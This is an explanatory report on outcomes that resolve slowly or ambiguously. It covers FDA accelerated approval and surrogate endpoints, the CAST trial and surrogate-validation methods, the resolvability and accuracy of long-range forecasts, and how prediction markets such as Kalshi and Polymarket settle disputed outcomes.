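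| Round | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams whose best model beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the fifth of claims rated highest and the fifth rated lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | about 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | about 32 points |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, below the 0.76 that human forecasters achieved on different claims. The baseline is easy to beat for anyone who knows the overall replication rate. Predicting 55% for every claim in the second round would have given a Brier score of 0.2475. The table counts only each team's best model, which overstates the teams' performance, especially in the third round, which had 41 claims.

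The organisers suggest that the third-round teams relied too much on the earlier replication rates. Predicting a 55% chance of replication for every claim would have scored 0.257 in that round, worse than the baseline, which is consistent with their explanation. That round's claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour, so the models may have learned patterns that did not carry over.

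In that round, teams made predictions for 46 claims. The organisers could score 41 of them (89%) because the claims came from a project that was already replicating them. Scoring predictions for the other 2,963 papers in Mody and colleagues' study would require someone to pay for replications.

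## Medical treatments judged by surrogate endpoints

The FDA lets some drugs onto the market because of an early sign that they work, such as shrinking tumours, and US law then requires their makers to finish testing whether patients benefit. An early measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about is called a *surrogate outcome*, or a *surrogate endpoint* when a medical trial judges a treatment by it.

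In cancer research, the outcome that matters most is usually *overall survival*, how long patients live. Common surrogates are the *response rate*, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, and *progression-free survival*, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Tumours can shrink within months, while a comparison of survival may take years. Tumours also rarely shrink on their own, so researchers can interpret a response rate without a comparison group. Survival is hard to interpret without one, because nobody knows how long the same patients would have lived on another treatment.

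### Accelerated approval

The FDA created its accelerated approval programme in 1992 for drugs that treat serious conditions. The maker needs a trial showing an effect on a surrogate that the FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. After approval, the maker must run a *confirmatory trial*. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if this trial succeeds, and can withdraw it if the trial fails. Each approval covers an *indication*, meaning the use of a drug for a particular disease and kind of patient, so one drug can have several approvals.

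Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, estimate that accelerated approval gives patients access to drugs about three years earlier. Of 102 cancer indications that the FDA later converted to full approval, 86 had received accelerated approval based on response rate and only one based on overall survival. The typical trial had 143 patients, and the trials for 70 of the 102 indications had no comparison group.

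A high response rate doesn't guarantee approval. In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew their application for accelerated approval of a lung cancer drug that had shrunk tumours in 48.2% of patients, after the FDA told them the data did not meet its requirements (BioSpace, *Merck, Daiichi Sankyo retract accelerated approval request for lung cancer ADC*).

### How many drugs turned out to help

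Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer indications that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017, each for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed that the drug improved survival or quality of life for 20 indications (43%) and showed no improvement in either for 19. The remaining 7 had no results yet. Two newer studies cover more indications.

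| | Liu and colleagues | Tibau and colleagues | Naci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of accelerated approval | 2013–2017 | 1992–2022 | 2012–2020 |
| Indications | 46 | 166 | 90 |
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) | 102 (61%) | 51 (57%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) | 30 (18%) | 16 (18%) |
| Still unconfirmed | 7 (15%) | 34 (20%) | 23 (26%) |
| Shown to extend life | 20 (43%), counting gains in quality of life | 34 of the 102 converted | 27 (30%) |

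The last column comes from *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the drugs until November 2024. It found evidence of no survival gain for 30 indications and was inconclusive for another 33. The share of indications in which the drugs extend life is therefore between 30%, if they do so in none of those 33, and 67%, if they do so in all of them.

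The FDA often converts approvals without trial evidence that the treatment helps patients live longer or better. In Liu and colleagues' data, at least 9 of the 29 conversions lacked such evidence. They also looked at all 48 conversions among indications approved since 2013. Of these, 19 relied on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival, and 7 on response rate, sometimes together with how long the response lasted. The remaining one went ahead despite a negative trial. An estimate of π therefore depends on whether a task counts as resolved when the FDA decides or when the medical question is answered.

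The confirmatory trial may also study different patients. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval was for a different indication, often an earlier stage of treatment. The original patients may never learn whether the drug helped people like them. Edward Cliff warns in the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that a change of indication can leave important questions unanswered, especially when the later trial is negative.

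The other drugs may still be useful despite these figures. In slow-growing cancers, patients often take further treatments after the trial drug, which can hide a real difference in survival. Cliff therefore recommends collecting good data on quality of life for these cancers. Tibau and colleagues found quality-of-life results for only 35 of 102 confirmatory trials, and 14 of the 35 showed a gain.

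Naci and colleagues estimate that early access also gave patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three approvals accounted for 68% of that total, and 41 of the 90 indications gave no gain.

### How long confirmation takes

Tibau and colleagues report a median of 3.1 years from accelerated approval to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Both figures probably underestimate the resolution delay, because they leave out the 34 indications still open in August 2024. The seven unresolved indications in Liu and colleagues' study had already been open for a median of 6.3 years.

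Limited follow-up also makes some trends in these data hard to interpret. For approvals between 2013 and 2017, Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. But a study published in 2024 could not have observed a 9.9-year wait for a drug approved in 2017, so part of the fall comes from limited follow-up. The time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years over the same period. Limited follow-up would lower that figure, so the rise is more believable.

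Favorable results also tend to come sooner. Indications with a survival gain in the confirmatory trial took a median of 2.15 years to convert, compared with 3.70 for the others. One likely reason is that a large difference between two groups can be detected after fewer deaths. Drugs that convert quickly are therefore better than average, and Tibau and colleagues advise patients and doctors to treat a long delay as a warning sign.

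Part of the delay is avoidable. Conversion to regular approval took 2.78 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.59 years when it was not. This comparison may overstate the effect of an early start, since companies may start trials sooner for drugs they believe in.

Deadlines have not solved the problem of slow confirmation. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* covers 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017, for which the FDA allowed a median of 49 months to complete confirmatory trials. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed their deadline.

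### What US rules require

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power over confirmatory trials, in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. As of 2026, the main provisions are:

- The FDA may require a trial to be underway before it grants accelerated approval, or by a set date afterwards. AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* quotes the law as saying "as appropriate", so the requirement is not automatic.
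- The FDA sets the conditions for the trial by the day of approval. According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), these may include enrolment targets and other milestones.
- Companies must report progress about every 180 days, as the FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* describes.
- The FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval.

According to RAPS, the FDA's revised draft guidance adds that the agency would not consider accelerated approval where an adequate confirmatory trial isn't feasible. That would exclude drugs whose benefit nobody could ever check.

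It is less clear how strictly the FDA will apply these powers. The agency published draft guidance on what "underway" means in January 2025, but Anbil's *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* reported in May 2026 that no final version had appeared. The draft allows exceptions, for example for some rare diseases, where enrolling patients is difficult (Akin Gump, *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval*).

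The provisions deal mostly with when the confirmatory trial happens, and much less with what it measures. For 23 of the 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017, every confirmatory trial used surrogate endpoints. The provisions also don't cover every drug that relies on a surrogate. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study that found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals that used surrogates to expand a drug's indications.

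### How a good marker can mislead

Suppose that 20% of patients with some disease have a risk marker, such as an abnormal blood test. Within a few years, 20% of patients with the marker die, compared with 5% of those without it. A new drug halves the share of patients with the marker, from 20% to 10%. If losing the marker lowered a patient's risk of death from 20% to 5%, and the drug had no other effect, the overall death rate would fall from 8% to 6.5%. But the drug also damages the heart, which adds 3 percentage points to every patient's risk, so the death rate rises to 9.5%.

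| | Patients with the marker | Deaths among them | Deaths among the rest | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 20% | 20% | 5% | 8.0% |
| Drug, as predicted from the marker | 10% | 20% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Drug, with the separate harm | 10% | 23% | 8% | 9.5% |

The drug improves the marker but kills more people than it saves. The marker still correlates strongly with death, even among patients who take the drug (23% against 8%), so even a strong correlation would not have revealed the problem. The same problem can arise when developers train an AI system on an early stand-in for the result they want.

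A small trial would miss the harm. A trial needs about 200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in the marker. It needs about 4,700 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 8.0% to 6.5%, and even more to detect the actual rise in deaths. The smaller trial size is a large part of the appeal of surrogates, and it is also why a trial designed around a surrogate provides so little information about deaths.

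The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) found a harm of this kind in the late 1980s. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that come too early, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore gave patients drugs to suppress the extra beats. CAST first tested whether a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, which was the surrogate endpoint. It then randomly assigned only the patients whose extra beats had been suppressed to receive such a drug or a placebo.

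For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, the investigators reported these results after an average of ten months:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from heart-rhythm disturbances | 43 | 16 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

About one extra patient died for every 21 treated with the drugs. The drugs suppressed the harmless-looking extra beats but could also set off fatal rhythms. Without the placebo group, a doctor could easily have blamed the deaths on the original heart attacks.

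### Prentice's criteria and evidence from many trials

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate. A test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check this with four criteria:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
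3. The surrogate is associated with the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the true outcome doesn't depend on the treatment.

The drug in the example meets the first three criteria, since it changes both the marker and the death rate. The fourth criterion requires the whole effect of the treatment to pass through the surrogate. The drug fails it because, among patients with the marker, 20% die without the drug and 23% die with it.

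The criteria are hard to use in practice. Checking the second and fourth requires a trial that measures the true outcome, which is the trial the surrogate was supposed to replace. A trial can also miss a leftover effect, particularly if it is small. A surrogate that meets the criteria for one drug may still fail for another with different side effects.

*Trial-level validation* instead uses many past randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome. Researchers work out each treatment's effect on both, then fit a line through the results, with one point per trial, to see how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome. Among individual patients, tumour shrinkage may be correlated with longer survival partly because the people whose tumours shrink were healthier to begin with. Comparing whole randomised groups removes that explanation.

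Suppose past trials show that deaths fall by 0.15 points on average for each point a drug lowers the marker, and that the true effects of individual drugs vary around this trend with a standard deviation of 1 point. A drug that lowers the marker by 10 points should then reduce deaths by 1.5 points, but the 95% range runs from 3.5 points fewer deaths to 0.5 points more. A drug would have to lower the marker by about 13 points before the range excluded an increase in deaths. Statisticians call this minimum reduction the *surrogate threshold effect*.

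The range applies only to drugs like those already tested. The harmful drug in the example lies 3 points from the line, which would be very surprising for a drug like the others but quite possible for one that works in a new way. For cancer drugs, Naci and colleagues describe response rate and progression-free survival as weakly to moderately associated with survival or quality of life.

### The surrogate index

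Economists have the same problem with social programmes, whose effects on people's lives can take decades to appear. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, in *The Surrogate Index* (2019), combine several early outcomes into one prediction of the late outcome. The method needs an experiment with early outcomes, and an older dataset on other people that includes both the early and the late ones. It works as follows:

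1. In the older data, estimate the average late outcome Y for people with early outcomes S and background characteristics X. This is the index, μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index in the control group from the average in the treatment group.

With random assignment, the estimated long-term effect is therefore

effect = E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | control]

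*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the surrogate index. *Unconfoundedness* means that, given X, the treatment is as good as randomly assigned, which a proper experiment ensures. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's fourth criterion, with X taken into account. *Comparability* means that the relation between early and late outcomes is the same in the older data as in the experiment.

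In the example with the marker, the index is 0.20 for a patient with the marker and 0.05 for one without. Its average is 0.080 in the control group and 0.065 in the treatment group, so the method mistakenly predicts the same benefit. Adding more early outcomes can help. The index could pick up the harm if it also included a heart scan that showed the damage and the older data included people with similar damage.

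Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment at several sites in California, for which researchers already had nine years of results. Using only employment in the first year and a half, they could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data. The errors can be smaller because the index ignores variation in the late outcome that is unrelated to the early ones. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, since early employment is much more closely related to later employment than extra heartbeats are to death.

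Companies have tested the index on their own customers. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared it with effects measured after two months in 200 experiments at Netflix. Of the changes with a significant positive index, 79% also passed on the two-month results, but the index missed 35% of the changes that passed at two months. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), index-based estimates after one month were indistinguishable from those using actual revenue over 18 months. However, a policy chosen to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy, so it matters how early outcomes are combined.

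Hidden causes are a further problem. Motivated people may find work sooner and also keep it longer. In the older data, early employment would then predict later employment partly because it is a sign of motivation. Predictions based on those data would overstate the long-term benefit of a programme that found people jobs without making them more motivated. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can happen even if the whole effect of the treatment passes through the early outcomes. In the worst case, the treatment improves the early outcome but worsens the late one, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* propose corrections that replace the surrogacy assumption with others that also need justification.

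The index doesn't remove the wait for the truth either. It works only if somebody has already followed an earlier group of people for nine years and the world hasn't changed too much since then.

### A checklist for accepting a surrogate

1. Name the outcome that the surrogate replaces, and say when people could observe it directly. If the wait is short, use the real outcome.
2. Look for randomised trials that measured both, and check that effects on the surrogate predicted effects on the outcome. A correlation among patients is not enough.
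3. Check that those trials covered similar patients and treatments that work in the same way.
4. List the ways in which the treatment could affect the outcome without changing the surrogate, and measure the likely harms directly. The trial should be large enough to detect a harm as big as the predicted benefit.
5. Convert the effect on the surrogate into a predicted effect on the real outcome, with a range. If the range includes serious harm, a good result on the surrogate alone should not settle the decision.
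6. Make sure that a trial of the real outcome has started, with a comparison group, a deadline and the same kind of patients.
7. Decide in advance which result, or how long a delay, would end the use of the treatment.
8. Keep the case open in the record until the real outcome arrives, even if a regulator has already made its decision.

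## Long-range forecasting questions that stay open

The writer of a forecasting question mostly chooses how long it will stay open, by setting its deadline. But someone must still be able to judge the question at the deadline, and more can go wrong the longer it stays open, so π tends to fall as the horizon grows. If 2% of open questions became impossible to judge each year, for example, 82% could still be judged after 10 years, 60% after 25 years and 13% after 100 years.

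### How a question becomes impossible to judge

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the accuracy of past forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, and found that it is hard to learn much from them.

Long-range forecasting questions often stay open partly because their wording is vague. One forecast from 1964 gave a date range of 1972 to 1988 for "reliable weather forecasts" but didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another gave 1971 to 1991 for a central data store with "wide access". The internet fits that description, but the decade in which it first did depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

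Precise forecasts can stay open too, if nobody publishes the right data. A 1967 forecast predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. Researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from the age of 15. A 1980 forecast predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The sources had figures for other years but not for 2000, and the answer also depends on what counts as a city. Muehlhauser warns that a government agency may stop measuring something reliably before a forecast about it falls due.

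The organisations that ask the questions can also disappear. The prediction market Intrade stopped trading in 2013. Even organisations that survive may not check their forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever checked how the forecasts turned out.

Most of the old forecasts were hard to grade even where the outcome was clear, because they came without probabilities. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good record for someone who was 50% sure of each but a poor one for someone who was 90% sure. Most of the old exercises also lacked a simple method for comparison, such as extending the past trend.

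### How many questions have resolved

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI progress, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reports that 69 of them (62%) had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about threats to humanity over periods as long as the rest of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions (22%) had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

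Neither percentage is an estimate of π, because many of the other questions were not yet due. Estimating π requires separate counts of the questions that are due and resolved, due but unresolved, and not yet due. Suppose 40 of 100 questions have passed their deadlines, and judges have resolved 34 and annulled 6. The 34 resolved questions are 85% of those due but only 34% of the total. If all 40 had short horizons, the 85% is weak evidence about how many of the other 60 will resolve.

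Tests of AI forecasters also have few results on long-range questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions in ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting, have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is correct for any test that began recently. Only two of the five horizons have come due in the Metaculus project on world statistics, whose *Forecasting Our World in Data* tournament drew on 20 professional forecasters as well as the public.

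### Accuracy after 5, 10 and 25 years

The best evidence on the accuracy of forecasts over decades comes from a side project of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions on whether borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

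The researchers classed people as experts if the topic was a large part of their careers or they had written about it. They also scored two simple methods, one that always forecast no change and one that always forecast the rate at which changes actually happened. Comparing forecasters with the second method is unfair to them, because they could not have known that rate. The scores are Brier scores, so lower is better.

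| Topic and horizon | Cases that changed | Always "no change" | Always the true rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
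| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

People could predict some things 25 years ahead. Expertise helped people forecast nuclear weapons but not borders. The topic mattered as much as the horizon, since experts' 25-year nuclear forecasts scored better than anyone's 5-year border forecasts.

The nuclear result rests on very few events. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and nothing else changed. The 12% in the table is five cases out of 42, because Pakistan and North Korea each count once for the 1988 forecasts and once for the 1997 ones. The researchers also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion paper, suggests that the questions may have been easier than those in other tournaments, or the forecasters unusually good, and its guess is that both are true.

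Judges also had to decide some unclear cases, such as whether the border between China and India had changed. Counting it as changed would have raised the average 25-year border score from 0.15 to 0.17. One disputed verdict out of 40 can therefore move the result by almost as much as the gap between the forecasters and the true-rate method.

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extended them. On these curves, the border forecasts become no better than a constant answer of 50% at just over 50 years. A constant 50% is a weak baseline for rare events, and the curves were fitted to three horizons in one period of history.

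### Forecasts from the existential-risk tournament

The institute's tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts on the topics and others "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 resolved questions. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple methods that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

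The participants underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025. The participants also overestimated progress in green technology. Experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

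The Olympiad question asked for the year of AI's first gold medal, so only people who expected fast progress could be proved right by 2025. This is the early-yes bias described earlier. The hydrogen question had a fixed date, so it does not have this bias.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

Many people would like to pick good long-range forecasters by their short-range records, because a 25-year track record takes too long to collect. Tetlock and colleagues found some support for this. Nuclear experts did better than non-experts at both 5 and 25 years, and forecasters who started out more accurate lost accuracy more slowly. On borders, experts had no advantage at either range.

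Part of this pattern comes from how the questions are worded. "Within 25 years" includes the first five, so a country that tests a weapon in year one counts as a yes at every horizon. The only yes at five years was Pakistan, which tested its weapons the year after the 1997 forecasts. Experts had given that a 58% chance on average, and non-experts 38%. Being right about Pakistan therefore improved a forecaster's score at 5, 10 and 25 years. A cleaner test would be whether accuracy in the first five years predicts accuracy on events in years 6 to 25.

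In the tournament, the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters therefore held similar views about the long term. This does not show whether short-range skill carries over, because their long-range accuracy is still unknown. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, which will allow the first comparison between accuracy at about three years and at about eight.

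Even if skill carries over, it may not help much. In 1997 Tetlock's group also gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Within | Average forecast, non-experts | Average forecast, experts on nuclear proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% | 5% |
| 25 years | 18% | 11% |
| 50 years | 30% | 29% |
| 100 years | 42% | 40% |

The experts scored better at 10 and 25 years because nobody used a nuclear weapon. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than everybody else. The absence of war is weak evidence about the risk, since even at a true chance of 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without nuclear war. The experts' forecasts for 2047 and 2097 are almost the same as everybody else's, so preferring the experts makes almost no difference for those years.

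*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extending track records to long horizons as an open problem. So far there is modest evidence for trusting the long-range forecasts of people with good short-range records on the same topic, and hardly any for trusting their forecasts on other topics.

### Intermediate questions

One kind of intermediate question asks about the same event with an earlier deadline. Comparing the answers can expose a poor forecast before either question resolves. If the risk is the same every year, an annual chance of f becomes 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ over T years, so 1% a year becomes 63% over a century. The experts' 40% over 100 years implies about 5% over the first ten years, which matches their ten-year forecast. The non-experts' 13% over ten years would imply 75% over a century, but they forecast 42%. They may have expected the risk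 to fall after 2007, or thought too little about how risk accumulates.

The outcome of an early question may not separate good forecasters from bad ones. The experts gave a 95% chance of ten years without nuclear war and the others gave 87%, so a decade without one only slightly favored the experts' view. Intermediate questions are more useful when events are frequent, or when forecasters can be asked about many countries at once.

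Another kind of question asks about a different, earlier event that would change the long-range forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend clusters of these early signs, each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another. Five signs that all depend on the price of computer chips would be little better than one. For AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away.

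An early sign is a surrogate outcome, so it can mislead in the same way as a blood marker. Forecasters can predict every sign correctly and still misjudge what the signs mean for 2050. They should therefore state in advance how likely the long-run outcome is if the sign appears and how likely it is if the sign doesn't. Those probabilities stay unscored until the long question resolves. Karger and colleagues also propose scoring forecasters in the meantime on how well they predict one another's answers.

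### Writing a question that will resolve

1. Write down what you want to know, in ordinary words, and keep it next to the final question.
2. Replace each vague word with a measure, a threshold and a date. Then imagine someone who knows the future but not your intentions, a check that Tetlock and colleagues call the clairvoyance test. If that person would have to ask what you meant, rewrite the question.
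3. Name the source that will settle the question and a fallback in case it ends. Save a copy of its current figures and definitions, and say whether later revisions count.
4. Choose a default outcome. If nobody could miss the event, as with a nuclear attack, the absence of reports can count as no. If the event might go unreported, annul the question instead. A default of no would raise the resolved fraction, but some of the verdicts would be wrong.
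5. Set the deadline for the event and a later date for the verdict, since statistics often come out a year or two late.
6. Add intermediate questions with their own dates, and record a probability for each date.
7. Record the forecast of a simple method, such as no change, on the day the question opens.
8. Name the judge and a successor, and set money aside for them. At two hours per question and $50 an hour, judging 200 questions costs $20,000. If nobody will have that money in 2050, write fewer questions.

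Muehlhauser notes that one could also leave almost any forecast vague and pay a human judge to interpret it later, but that this can be prohibitively expensive. Forecasters would also have to predict how the judge will interpret the forecast.

### One vague forecast made resolvable

A forecast from 1983 said that large corporate farms "developed and managed by absentee owners" would not account for a significant number of farms by 2000. Muehlhauser asks what counts as large and what counts as significant. Someone who wanted to ask about the same thing today might write:

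*Will the US Census of Agriculture for 2037 show that corporations not held by a family operate at least 2% of US farms?*

The US Department of Agriculture takes this census every five years and sorts farms by legal form. The 2022 results came out in 2024, so the 2037 figures should appear around 2039. If the department hasn't published them by the end of 2041, the judge uses the closest figure from its annual farm survey, or voids the question if there isn't one. The 2027 and 2032 censuses provide intermediate questions with the same wording. Each question takes perhaps an hour of the judge's paid time.

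The new question no longer covers absentee owners. A family corporation may have owners in another state, and people who work on a farm may own it through a company that no single family holds. If a pension fund buys land and rents it to local farmers, the census counts the tenants' farms, although this may be the kind of change that worried people in 1983. The new question also leaves out size, and 1.9% and 2.1% count as opposite answers.

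We can roughly estimate this loss. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that absentee-owned corporate farms will be significant by 2037. If they are, the census share has a 70% chance of reaching 2%, and if they aren't, it has a 10% chance. The probability of a yes is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 28%. After a yes, the forecaster should be 75% confident that the original concern came true (0.21/0.28), and after a no, about 12%. The new question will almost certainly resolve, but one in four of its yes answers would be wrong about the original concern.

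## Disputed and ambiguous outcomes in prediction markets

Even a carefully written question needs somebody to decide how it turned out, and in a prediction market that decision determines who gets paid. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 60%. The losing side has a reason to dispute an unclear decision, and on one large platform every dispute is publicly recorded.

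### Who decides

Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), decides outcomes itself. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, it applies the rules and data source written into each contract, which takes from one hour to more than twelve after the market closes, mostly depending on when the source's data arrive. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that in unclear cases a committee of the board can make a binding decision, with no independent appeal. It also reports that if Kalshi considers the outcome impossible to determine, it can pay everyone at the last traded price, which leaves no yes or no to score a forecast against.

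On 28 February 2026 Kalshi halted an Iran market, which had $21.7 million of trading, after the person it concerned died. It later paid out at the last price before the death. Two days after the halt, Kalshi filed a rule change with the CFTC that explicitly allows this, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. At Metaculus, where people forecast for scores instead of trading contracts, staff also decide outcomes and can annul a question.

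Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, resolved disputes itself in its early years. Since 2022 it has left them to UMA, an outside service whose token holders vote. A Wall Street Journal analysis, republished as Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, notes that this supported Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform beyond US regulation. As of October 2026, the procedure that Polymarket sets out in its documentation is:

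1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the proposal is wrong or too early.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, it stands.
3. After a dispute, someone makes a new proposal, which people can dispute in the same way.
4. If somebody disputes that one too, people submit evidence and argue on the chat platform Discord for 24 to 48 hours.
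5. UMA's token holders vote for about 48 hours. Each vote counts in proportion to the holder's tokens, and UMA penalises those who vote with the minority.

Under Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose a resolution, but many markets now restrict who can. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that UMA approved a whitelist of proposers on 6 August 2025. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires proposers to have made at least five proposals in the past six months, with more than 95% of them accurate. Markets on whether a price will go up or down within a short window don't use UMA, because a formula settles them using a Chainlink data feed.

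Polymarket plans to change its system again by moving new markets to rebuilt software, tentatively on 2 November 2026. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) says the new software can draw outcomes from UMA, Chainlink and other sources.

### How often people dispute an outcome

*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,334 disputes against 2,123,464 proposals in Polymarket's records up to 1 September 2026, or 0.2%. Each proposal counts equally, whatever the size of its market, and a market with two disputed proposals counts twice. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) counts events instead, and reports that users had disputed 558 of 140,582 events, or 0.4%, by October 2025.

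The disputed share is much larger when measured by money. Trading on the disputed events in Wen and colleagues' data totaled $972 million. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) puts all trading on Polymarket in 2025 at over $33 billion, which would make the disputed share about 3%. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, but total trading would have to be above $240 billion for the share to be as low as 0.4%.

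One reason for the difference is that a dispute costs the same however much is at stake. Suppose a trader would gain $100,000 if the verdict changed, and must risk two bonds, totaling $1,500, to force a vote. Disputing pays on average if the chance of success is above about 1.5%. Someone with $50 in a market has too little to gain to risk $1,500, so a wrong outcome in a small market may stand. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* describes a baseball market that resolved wrongly, and notes that the system relies on someone being available to dispute a bad proposal. The dispute rate therefore depends on the money at stake as well as how unclear the outcomes are.

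The error rate of proposers is the closest substitute for a rate of overturned outcomes. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* covers the three months before the whitelist began. The 40 addresses on the first list had made 96% of the proposals, with an accuracy of 99.7%, compared with 85.8% for all other addresses. These figures imply that about 0.9% of proposals were wrong, and that the other addresses made two thirds of the errors. Removing those addresses should therefore cut errors by about 65%. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% in the first month of enforcement, and disputes by 68%.

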